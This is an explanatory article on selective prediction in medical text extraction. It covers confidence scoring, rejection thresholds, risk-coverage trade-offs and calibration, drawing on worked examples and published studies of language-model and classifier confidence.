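# Selective prediction in medical text extraction: trading coverage for accuracy

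## Rejecting uncertain extractions: the basic trade-off

Medical text extraction uses software to turn free text about patients and drugs into structured data, such as codes, yes/no answers and lists, which researchers can store in a database and count. The texts include clinic notes, pathology and radiology reports, and medicine labels. *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text* (Liu, Blake and colleagues, 2025) puts the unstructured share of electronic medical records at up to 80%. Hospitals and research groups have long paid people to read these documents and fill in forms by hand, but large language models now do some of the reading.

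Medical text extraction systems make mistakes, and selective prediction is a way of managing them. The system gives each extraction a confidence score, uses those that score above a threshold without human review, and passes the rest to a person. This automates fewer extractions, but if higher scores do indicate greater accuracy, a smaller share of the automated ones is wrong. The right threshold depends on how the data will be used. Errors that are acceptable in a national count of pneumonia cases would be dangerous in one patient's list of drug doses.

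### What the software extracts, and for whom

Take a short invented clinic note:

> Core biopsy of the left breast showed invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2, without lymphovascular invasion. Started tamoxifen 20 mg by mouth daily.

A cancer registry would want a coded field from this note, such as 8500/3, the code for invasive ductal carcinoma in the international classification of tumours. Someone studying how tumours spread might need only a yes/no variable for whether the pathologist saw tumour cells in the small vessels, which for this note is "no". A drug-safety team would want a list of entities: tamoxifen, 20 mg, by mouth, daily.

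All three kinds of output are used in practice. Clinical registries collect uniform data, mostly in coded fields, to track how patients with a given disease or treatment fare. Liu and colleagues found fifteen studies that used software to fill registries, six of them from pathology reports. Manual abstraction is slow and expensive, and some of the studies they cite put the human error rate above 28%. Such errors also affect how extractions are judged, because the reference label, the answer each extraction is compared with, usually comes from a human abstractor.

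Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example of extracting yes/no variables in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*. They had two readers label 380 notes for the presence or absence of 29 conditions, then tested language models on the same task. Lists of entities can get very long. For example, in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract 128,906 entities, including drug names, conditions and adverse events, from 1,000 US drug labels.

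Extracted items often depend on each other. *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries* describes a task in which each entry has a drug name and up to five other fields (dosage, mode, frequency, duration and reason), each of which must be linked to the right drug. A correctly copied "20 mg" is therefore still an error if it is linked to the wrong drug.

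Drug makers have an interest too, because they can submit evidence from health records to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the summary of FDA guidance in GMP Compliance's *Real-World Data*, a study protocol that relies on AI to extract data elements from free text should specify, among other things, the metrics for validating the method.

### Definitions

A *predictor* $f$ takes a piece of text $x$ and returns an answer $f(x)$. A *confidence score* $\kappa(x)$ is a number that ranks the answers from most to least trustworthy. The *threshold* $\tau$ is the score at or above which the system accepts an answer:

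$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 \text{ (reject)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Coverage* is the share of items that the system accepts. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those accepted items. For $n$ items, with $\ell_i = 1$ when answer $i$ is wrong and $0$ when it is right,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)}.$$

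Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, apply the same definitions to another biomedical task, identifying molecules from mass spectra. They clarify that rejecting a prediction means keeping it as a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can handle, not deleting it.

The formula for selective risk does not define what counts as an error, and the definition chosen can change the measured risk considerably. In their work on radiology reports, Shrestha and Kim count an entity as correct only if its text span and label both match the physicians' annotation exactly. A looser rule that gave credit for overlapping words would result in a lower measured risk for the same output.

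Two older measures come from information retrieval:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right extractions}}{\text{all extractions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right extractions}}{\text{facts present in the text}}.$$

For extracted facts, selective risk is one minus the precision of the accepted facts. Recall has no equally simple equivalent in selective prediction, because its denominator includes facts that the system never extracted.

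Lowering the threshold step by step, from a value that rejects every extraction to one that accepts them all, gives a coverage and a selective risk at each step. Plotting selective risk against coverage produces the *risk-coverage curve*. The curve shows every trade-off available with a given predictor and score, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on it.

### One thousand drug doses

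Suppose a system extracts 1,000 drug doses from clinic notes and 60 of them are wrong. Sorted by confidence, the top 700 contain 7 errors and the other 300 contain 53. A threshold between the two groups gives this:

| | Doses | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 700 | 693 | 7 | 1.0% |
| Rejected | 300 | 247 | 53 | 17.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 6.0% |

Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 1%. The errors in the unreviewed data have dropped from 60 to 7, and the price is 300 doses for someone to check. Most of that checking only confirms what the machine had already found: about five in six of the rejected doses were right. (The reviewer will also get some wrong, which the table ignores.)

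Recall moves the other way. Suppose the notes contained 1,175 doses. If the team accepted every extraction, recall would be 940/1,175, or 80%. If it used only the extractions above the threshold, recall would fall to 693/1,175, or 59%. A reviewer who confirmed the 247 correct doses among those rejected would bring recall back to 80%, and correcting misread doses would raise it a little further. But a dose that the software missed entirely has no score, so it can't reach a reviewer at any threshold.

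Anyone who picks a point on the curve has to fix one quantity and let the other follow. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions. In the "bounded-improvement" model one fixes a ceiling on the risk and maximizes coverage. In the "bounded-abstention" model one fixes a floor under coverage and minimizes risk. A clinic that can afford to check 300 doses a week is in the second position, and has to live with whatever error rate comes out. If the use of the data dictates the error, the problem takes the first form:

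$$\text{maximize coverage} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{selective risk} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the *error tolerance*, the highest selective risk that this use can accept. At $\alpha = 1\%$ the threshold in the example just qualifies. It does so on these 1,000 doses, with the answers already known. In practice one chooses the threshold on a *calibration set*, labelled examples kept out of training, and the error rate on new notes may turn out higher.

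### The other "coverage"

The word has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that often turns up in the same papers. A conformal method in its basic form returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For a tumour's grade it might return "2 or 3". Coverage there is the probability that the set contains the truth, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the standard guarantee as

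$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \mathcal{C}(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the prediction set and $\alpha$ is now the permitted chance of missing the truth.

A method can have high coverage in this sense without automating anything. When $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$ exceeds 1, as it does with nine training examples and $\alpha = 5\%$, the method returns every possible label. The set is then certain to contain the right answer, but it doesn't rule out any of the wrong ones.

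A single paper can use "coverage" in both senses. Shrestha and Kim write of "formal coverage guarantees" in the conformal sense, but the "Cov." column in their results gives the share of extractions accepted. From here on, coverage means the share accepted.

### From character recognition to deep networks

C. K. Chow published on the reject option in 1957, in a paper on character recognition that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Later authors usually start from Chow's 1970 version, which assigns penalties to errors and rejections and minimizes the expected total, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, note that this early work assumed fully known probability distributions. They replaced the penalties with a trade-off between risk and coverage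 because, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), the penalty for a rejection often cannot be specified. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a system that receives an error limit of, say, 2% and delivers the largest coverage possible within it. They also proved that, for some data, even a simple linear classifier can guarantee zero errors only by rejecting everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to trained image classifiers. They used the network's largest output as the confidence score and searched for a threshold that would keep the true error below a chosen limit with 99.9% probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among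 the network's five best guesses.

In *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) recommend coverage–accuracy curves as one of the tools for deciding when to send an uncertain case to a person. These curves plot accuracy where the risk-coverage curve plots error.

### Two limits

How much can rejection achieve? Some of the answer is arithmetic, and holds for any confidence score whatever.

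Let $a$ be the base accuracy, the share of answers that are right when the system accepts everything. Out of $n$ items, $an$ are right. Now accept only a share $c$ of them, that is, $cn$ items. At best all $an$ right answers are among these, so the accuracy of the accepted items cannot exceed $an/cn$. It cannot exceed 1 either:

$$\text{accuracy at coverage } c \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

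*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls this the perfect-ordering upper bound. For the 1,000 doses, $a = 0.94$, so at 98% coverage no score can lift accuracy above 0.94/0.98, or 95.9%. At 70% coverage the bound is 100%, and the system reached 99%. Its 700 accepted doses included 7 errors that a perfect ranking would have placed below the threshold.

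The same reasoning gives a limit on coverage. Write $e = 1 - a$ for the base error and imagine a perfect ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one. The system can accept all the right answers, a share $1-e$ of the total, and then go on accepting wrong ones until they use up the tolerance. At that point the right answers make up a share $1-\alpha$ of everything accepted, so $(1-e)/c = 1-\alpha$, and

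$$c_{\max} = \min\left(1, \frac{1-e}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

For the doses at $\alpha = 1\%$, a perfect ranking would give a maximum coverage of 0.94/0.99, just under 95%. The system could accept 949 of the 1,000 doses, 940 right and 9 wrong, since one more error would push the error rate over 1%. That would leave 51 doses for the reviewer, compared with 300 under the actual ranking.

The base error rate alone therefore only loosely limits coverage. Even at a tolerance of zero, the ceiling on coverage is 94%. At a tolerance of 6% or more it is 100%, because the system already meets the target without rejecting anything. How close the system gets to this ceiling depends on *ranking quality*, which is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones. If the score were no better than random, about 6% of the accepted doses would be wrong at every level of coverage, and a team with a tolerance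 of 1% could automate essentially none of them.

Real systems fall between these extremes, sometimes nearer the bad one. The image network that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, had an accuracy of 93.5%, close to that of the invented dose extractor. At an error tolerance of 1%, it could have covered at most 94.5% of the images, but it covered 78.6%. Some of that shortfall arises because the guarantee requires a stricter threshold than the bare error count would. At a tolerance of 5%, the gap is much smaller, with a ceiling of 98.5% and coverage of 96.0%.

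The gap was wider for clinical notes in Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*. They sorted orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six diagnostic categories. They accepted a prediction only if its confidence was high, the symptoms in the note supported it, and a check for language problems found nothing. On 5,000 held-out records, accuracy rose from 71.5% with everything accepted to 84.4% at 72.3% coverage. The bound at that coverage is 98.9%. That means about 560 of some 1,425 errors were still accepted, while about 520 of the 1,385 notes sent for review had been classified correctly. The rule helps, but an error rate of nearly 16% among accepted notes would be too high for many uses.

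A system can have high base accuracy and still rank its extractions poorly. In the drug-label study by Shrestha and Kim, a second language model judged 97.7% of the entities with confidence scores to be correct. At an error tolerance of 3%, the system could accept practically all of them, as the formula predicts. At 1%, the formula gives a maximum of 98.7%, but the system accepted none because no single cut-off on the score produced a group with an error rate that low.

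A perfect ranking is an unfair standard, since it requires knowing which answers are right. Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between actual performance and this standard into five parts: ambiguity in the data that no model could resolve, a model too weak for the task, errors in the ranking itself, noise from small samples, and a remainder that includes *distribution shift*, a difference between the documents used to set the threshold and those that arrive later. In medical text, the first would include a report so vaguely worded that two abstractors code it differently.

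*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When scores are well calibrated, items scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual ways of improving calibration rescale the scores but rarely change their ranking. If every score in the dose example were halved, and the threshold with them, the same 700 doses would pass, with the same 7 errors.

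## How a system scores its confidence in an extraction

A confidence score can come from the probabilities inside a classifier or a language model, from running the extraction several times, from asking the model how sure it is, or from checking the extracted value against the rest of the record. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 such methods for language models.

Most studies measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

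AUROC does not measure how many answers are right, so a high value does not guarantee that a system can accept many answers without review. Alzaid, Pergola and colleagues (2024), in *Large multimodal model‐based standardisation of pathology reports with confidence*, used GPT-4 Turbo to extract fields from bowel cancer reports and checked 240 reports by hand. For detailed lymph node status, the AUROC was 0.93, but only 61% of the extractions were right. For the number of cancerous nodes, the AUROC was 0.66, and 92% were right. If up to 8% of accepted answers may be wrong, a system could accept every node count but at most 66% of the lymph node statuses (0.61/0.92), even if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

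### Classifier probabilities

A classifier that sorts reports into categories produces a probability for each category, and the probabilities sum to 1. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the highest and $p_{(2)}$ for the second highest. Three common scores are

$$\kappa_{\text{top}} = p_{(1)}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{gap}} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{p_{(1)}}{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

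$H$ is the entropy. It is zero when one category has all the probability and largest when every category has an equal share.

Suppose a classifier chooses among five values for tumour grade: 1, 2, 3, 4 and "not stated". For report A it gives grade 2 a probability of 0.70 and grade 3 the remaining 0.30. For report B it gives grade 2 a probability of 0.80 and each of the other four values 0.05.

| | Top probability | Gap | Entropy | Ratio |
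| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Report B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.03 |

The top probability and the gap both rank B above A, but the ratio reverses the order because B's remaining probability is spread over four values. The better order depends on which mistakes the classifier makes. If it mostly confuses neighbouring grades, A is the riskier report.

For a yes/no variable the choice makes no difference. Once $p_{(1)}$ is known, so is $p_{(2)}$, and all three scores rise together.

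*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared such scores on classifiers trained for medical text, but not on large language models. Its main measure is 0 for random rejection, 1 for perfect rejection and negative for anything worse than random, and it covers rejection rates up to 50%. On five small mental-health datasets, the top probability, the gap and the entropy gave identical results, as they must when there are only two categories. Predicting death in hospital also has two outcomes, yet the article reports 0.38 for the top probability and −0.27 for the other two, so those figures cannot all be right. A reversed sign may be the cause, since the article wrongly describes low entropy as a mark of uncertainty.

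Outpatient records with 363 possible diagnoses offer a fairer comparison. There the top probability scored 0.40, the gap 0.38 and the entropy 0.37, so the choice of formula mattered little. (Researchers have also compared scores of this kind on cancer registry reports.)

All three formulas use probabilities that must sum to 1 over the categories in the training data, so a report about an unfamiliar disease still gets a familiar label, sometimes with a high probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried two remedies. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction 20 times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. Distance methods measure how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from those of the training examples. The team also tested hybrids that combine a distance with the top probability.

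| Score | Death in hospital | Outpatient diagnosis | Hospital billing codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Dropout (variance) | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Distance (Mahalanobis) | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid (HUQ-RDE) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Hybrid (HUQ2-DDU) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

No method was best in every case. Dropout scored highest on predicting death but did worse than random on the billing codes, where each record can have several of 50 codes. The hybrids were the most consistent, but the top probability, which requires no extra computation, came within 0.11 of the best score in every column. The outpatient results come from a single trained model, so they don't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

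### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on everything before it. For an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the probability of the whole answer is their product. Since a product shrinks with length, many systems use the geometric mean instead:

$$\kappa_{\text{tok}} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{m} q_j\right)^{1/m} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln q_j\right).$$

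One weak token pulls the mean down, though by less in a longer span. Suppose the model gives the token "20" a probability of 0.50 and every other token 0.99, and treat each word as one token:

| Extracted span | Tokens | Product | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 mg | 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 20 mg by mouth daily | 5 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Started tamoxifen 20 mg by mouth daily for five years | 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

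The dose has the same low probability in all three rows, but the longest span would still pass a threshold of 0.9. Multiplying the token probabilities has the opposite fault, because it penalizes long answers. A 50-token answer with every token at 0.99 scores only 0.61. A team that cares about the dose can score the digits separately or use the lowest token probability in the span.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared averaged and summed log-probabilities on multiple-choice questions outside medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on school science questions, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.555, barely better than chance, and summing gave 0.753. With a distilled DeepSeek model on questions about common misconceptions, averaging did better, at 0.614 against 0.578. The two rules sometimes choose different answers, so the AUROCs reflect differences in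 the answers as well as in the confidence scores.

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single token. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. AUROC ranged from 0.71 for the weakest model to 0.87 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right on 98% of answers above its best cut-off and 66% of those below it. The authors chose that cut-off using the same questions, which makes it look slightly better than it is. Extraction also differs from exam questions because the answer is usually longer and the model is given the source text.

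A token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, given the input. If the model splits its probability between "20 mg" and "20 milligrams", the score falls even though both are right. If scanning software misreads a smudged 20 in a report as 80, the model may copy "80" with near certainty. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) makes this second point about business invoices, where errors often come from poor scans.

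Some providers also withhold these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for that reason.

### Agreement across repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt when some randomness is allowed. A system can run the extraction $k$ times, keep the most common answer, and use the share of runs that produced it as the confidence score. This method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but it takes about $k$ times as much computation as a single run.

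Alzaid and colleagues collected 20 extractions of each field, using two differently worded prompts. They then used another GPT-4 Turbo prompt to check the winning answer ten times. Their confidence score averages five percentages, including the agreement among the extractions and the share of checks that confirmed the answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 across fields. The AUROC for tumour grade was 0.72, but this is based on only a few errors, because 99% of grades were correct in 240 reports.

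Agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer across runs, so a repeated mistake can receive high confidence. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight runs out of ten and so receives a confidence of 0.8.

In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted survival times and response rates from cancer trial reports. Their system filled in a table, reread the source over three rounds of correction, and labelled each entry by how stable it had been.

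| Label | Entries | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 741 | 670 | 90.4% |
| Medium | 29 | 12 | 41.4% |
| Low | 34 | 8 | 23.5% |

The labels clearly separate correct entries from wrong ones, but 71 of the 114 wrong entries were labeled "high" because so few entries had any other label. Ren and colleagues traced 50 of the 71 to problems in the sources, such as two published versions of a trial with different numbers, or low-resolution figures, where rereading does little to correct the error.

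Agreement between runs also produces few distinct scores, which can distort an evaluation. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared five confidence scores on four non-medical datasets, using the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of items rejected. With four runs per item, agreement gives only a few points on this curve. It ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when straight lines joined the points, but last, at 0.683, when the curve was drawn in steps, which count only the thresholds that exist. The probability of the answer token, which is nearly continuous, scored 0.723 with both methods.

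### Asking the model

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 along with its answer, but the scores tend to be high, round numbers. In tests by Bentegeac and colleagues, every model's scores were typically above 80 and in multiples of five, whether its answer was right or wrong. AUROC for stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, and token probability had a higher AUROC for each of the nine models. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* similarly reports that the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy never exceeded 0.124 for questions about radiology reports, and that Grok's stated confidence was 10 out of 10 on 69% of its answers.

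When a model gives its confidence in round numbers, there are few thresholds to choose from. Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. Anyone who needed an accuracy of at least 98% would have had to send another 16% of the reviews to a person, because the first threshold fell short by 0.1 percentage points.

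Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated number. If the model writes "95" but gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, the expected value is 88 for the tens plus 5 for the units, or 93. This produced at least 630 distinct scores on each dataset, and meeting the 2% tolerance then required rejecting only 28.1% of the reviews. The method needs access to token probabilities, which teams using stated confidence often lack.

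In *self-verification*, the model sees its own answer again and judges whether it is true or false. The score is the probability it gives to "True". Phalod tested this on five small open models, again with non-medical multiple-choice questions:

| Questions and model | Averaged token score | Summed token score | Self-verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
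| Science, DeepSeek distilled 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Misconceptions, Qwen 7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Misconceptions, TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

These are AUROC values. For Qwen 7B on science questions, self-verification was worth the second call to the model. At an error tolerance of 10%, it raised coverage to 46%, compared with 33% for the summed score and under 1% for the averaged score. On common misconceptions, the summed score beat self-verification without a second call. TinyLlama's judgements were worse than chance, which is consistent with the idea that a model that has learned a falsehood will also confirm it. Phalod treats that explanation as a possibility, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Changing the opening sentence of the verification prompt lowered one model's AUROC on misconceptions from 0.620 to 0.548.

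Cacioli (2026), *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, reports a much larger failure. Twenty models answered 524 questions on reasoning, attention and social understanding, none of them about medical text. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of the questions correctly. It kept 18.1% of its answers, and 25.3% of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the ones it withdrew. Accepting only its most confident 10% of answers would have given an accuracy of 11.3%.

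DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.031, so reversing its score would have ranked the answers almost perfectly. A team could discover this with a small labelled sample. Reversing the score would not fix other models' failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew. Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five of 524 answers. Even among the 14 models whose confidence Cacioli classed as valid, the average AUROC was only 0.624, and accepting the most confident 70% of answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

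### Checking the value

A team can also test the extracted value itself. A heart rate of 700 is wrong however high its token probabilities, and a tumour cannot be both 20 mm and 5 cm wide. Yu, Martin and colleagues built such checks into CMR-EXTR, a system that extracts 52 values from heart MRI reports (*Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, 2026). They used a large open model to extract values from 1,100 reports, had people review the doubtful ones, and trained a much smaller model on the results that a hospital can run offline.

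CMR-EXTR's confidence score is the plain average of three parts. The plausibility part compares a value $v$ with the published mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for that measurement:

$$S_{\text{dist}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v-\mu}{6\sigma}\right)^2\right).$$

The stability part comes from three runs with slight randomness. It compares each pair of results by

$$s_{i,j} = \exp\left(-2\,\frac{|v_i - v_j|}{v_i + v_j}\right)$$

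and averages the three pairs. This gives partial credit to near misses, where a simple vote would treat 50 and 51 as a disagreement. The consistency part uses 22 formulas that link the measurements. The ejection fraction, for instance, equals the volume of blood pumped per beat divided by the volume of the full chamber. The system calculates what a value should be from the others and compares the two with the same expression. If a measurement has no reference range or appears in no formula, that part of its score defaults to 0.7.

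The threshold is also 0.7. Yu and colleagues checked 100 values below it and 100 above it, and found that 42 of the lower group and one of the higher group were wrong. That is a strong separation, but far fewer values fall below the threshold than above it. During preparation of the training data, fewer than 1% of values were doubtful enough to need review. Most errors could therefore be among the accepted values. If 100 values in 10,000 fell below the threshold, they would contain 42 errors, while the other 9,900 would contain 99 at an error rate of 1%. However, one error in 100 is too little evidence to estimate that rate precisely, and the true number of errors could be far lower. On 220 held-out reports, the finished system got 99.65% of all values right, with only 40 errors.

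The score is tolerant because it averages three parts, so two good results can offset a bad one. A value six standard deviations from the mean still gets 0.61 for plausibility. With full marks for stability and the default for consistency, its average is 0.77, so it passes. Implausibility alone would cause a rejection only beyond about eight standard deviations. Similarly, if a report gives 80 ml pumped from a chamber of 160 ml, the ejection fraction is 50%. If the system extracts 60%, consistency falls only to 0.83, and full marks on the other two parts bring the average to 0.94. A stricter design would reject any value that fails a single check, but it would give reviewers more work.

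When a consistency check fails, the error may be in the extraction, in one of the values it was compared with, or in the doctor's original report, and the check does not show which.

Names and other text can't be checked with formulas, but a system can look for the value in the source. Kumar's invoice system checks whether each extracted value appears anywhere in the scanned text. This catches invented values but not a "20 mg" that the note gives for a different drug. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on business forms by locating the place on the page that supports each value. It scores the value and the location separately, because either can be right when the other is wrong. It also counts how many places on the page contain the value, which is a useful warning when the same number occurs several times.

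### Combining the signals

These scores fail for different reasons, so a combination may do better than any one of them. Kumar's system, ExtractConf, runs two prompts on the same invoice. With the first, the model looks for each field in turn and tends to invent values for missing fields. With the second, it extracts whatever the page contains and tends to overlook small print. A trained classifier then combines 40 measurements, including token probabilities, the agreement between the two prompts and the legibility of the scan. On 267 test fields it reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.744 for agreement across five runs, 0.705 for mean token probability and 0.692 for stated confidence. Measures of the scan alone reached 0.896, but they would not be available for clinical notes typed directly into a computer.

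Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, up from a base accuracy of 73.3%. That is impossible as stated, because accuracy at 80% coverage cannot exceed the $a/c$ limit of 0.733/0.80, or 91.6%. About 196 of the 267 fields were right, and 80% coverage means accepting about 214, so at least 18 accepted fields must have been wrong, whereas 99.1% accuracy would mean only about two were.

Both figures seem to come from the same test set, so a difference in data probably doesn't explain the conflict. Two of Kumar's baselines accept every field in that set, and their reported F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.846 implies a base accuracy of about 73%. The paper's abstract reports the 99.1% for "the top confidence band" but doesn't give the band's size. If the 99.1% is correct, that band can hold at most 74% of the fields. The AUROC may still be sound, but the coverage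 claim can't be used to estimate how much a similar system could automate.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual test of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Sort the $n$ items into bins by score, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin $b$, compare the average score with the share of answers that are right, then average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of items $n_b$:

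$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\,\big|.$$

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tests image cases, not text extraction. Gemini 3 Pro's first stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.208. The share of 20 runs that gave the most common answer had an ECE of 0.168 when used as the confidence score, but the uncertainty intervals for the two overlap widely.

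A confidence score can have a low ECE without being useful. If 940 of 1,000 extracted doses are right and every dose gets a score of 0.94, the ECE is zero, but the score cannot distinguish right doses from wrong ones. Harikrishnan and colleagues found a less obvious example. On one set of forms, their untrained model located the supporting text correctly for only 1.9% of fields. Its confidence score for those locations was low almost everywhere, which produced an excellent ECE of 0.006 and an excellent AUROC of 0.980. At a threshold of 0.80, 1% of the fields were accepted.

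Ranking can also improve while calibration gets worse. When Phalod replaced the averaged token score with self-verification for Qwen 7B on science questions, AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886, but ECE also rose, from 0.166 to 0.239.

The standard repair for calibration is temperature scaling. For a single score $s$, it computes

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

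with one positive number $T$ fitted on labelled examples. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. Each step in the formula preserves order, so $s_i > s_j$ exactly when $s'_i > s'_j$. As with the halved dose scores, the top 70% of extractions therefore stay the same. A team that keeps its threshold at 0.9 will see the 0.95 item drop out, but it could have had the same result by raising the threshold on the old scores.

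ExtractConf's results are consistent with this. One recalibration method cut its ECE from 0.199 to 0.048 and left the AUROC at 0.928. Another, isotonic regression, cut the ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.926. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same value, and the resulting ties can slightly reduce ranking quality.

Rescaling a classifier's full set of probabilities can change how reports rank by confidence. With a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root, then divided by the sum of the roots. If report A has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, its top probability falls to 0.60. If report B has one of 0.80 and four of 0.05, its top probability falls to 0.50, so B drops from above A to below it. In Phalod's tests, this sort of temperature scaling lowered one model's AUROC from 0.611 to 0.586.

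Rescaling the scores separately for each field, as Alzaid and colleagues did, also changes the order. The ranking within a field stays the same, but a tumour grade may now rank above a node count that used to be ahead of it. This matters to any team that sets one threshold for a whole record. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried a common threshold for 50 billing codes, rejecting single codes instead of whole records. Rejecting the least certain 10% improved the F1 score much more than rejecting whole records did. Rejecting more made the score fall sharply, because the probabilities for some codes tended to be low and the threshold discarded too many correct ones. Calibration can also differ between kinds of document, as Shrestha and Kim found with drug labels and radiology reports. A common threshold therefore needs scores that mean the same thing for every field and document type; otherwise,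 each needs its own threshold.

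## Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

If the scores are well calibrated, a team can calculate its threshold from how much harm an error does and how much effort it takes to have a person read the record. It doesn't have to find the threshold by trial and error.

### Two thresholds for a yes/no variable

Take a yes/no variable, such as whether a patient has glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the answer is yes. The system can answer yes, answer no or abstain. A false positive costs $c_{\text{FP}}$, a false negative costs $c_{\text{FN}}$, an abstention costs $c_{\text{abstain}}$, and a right answer costs nothing. The expected costs are

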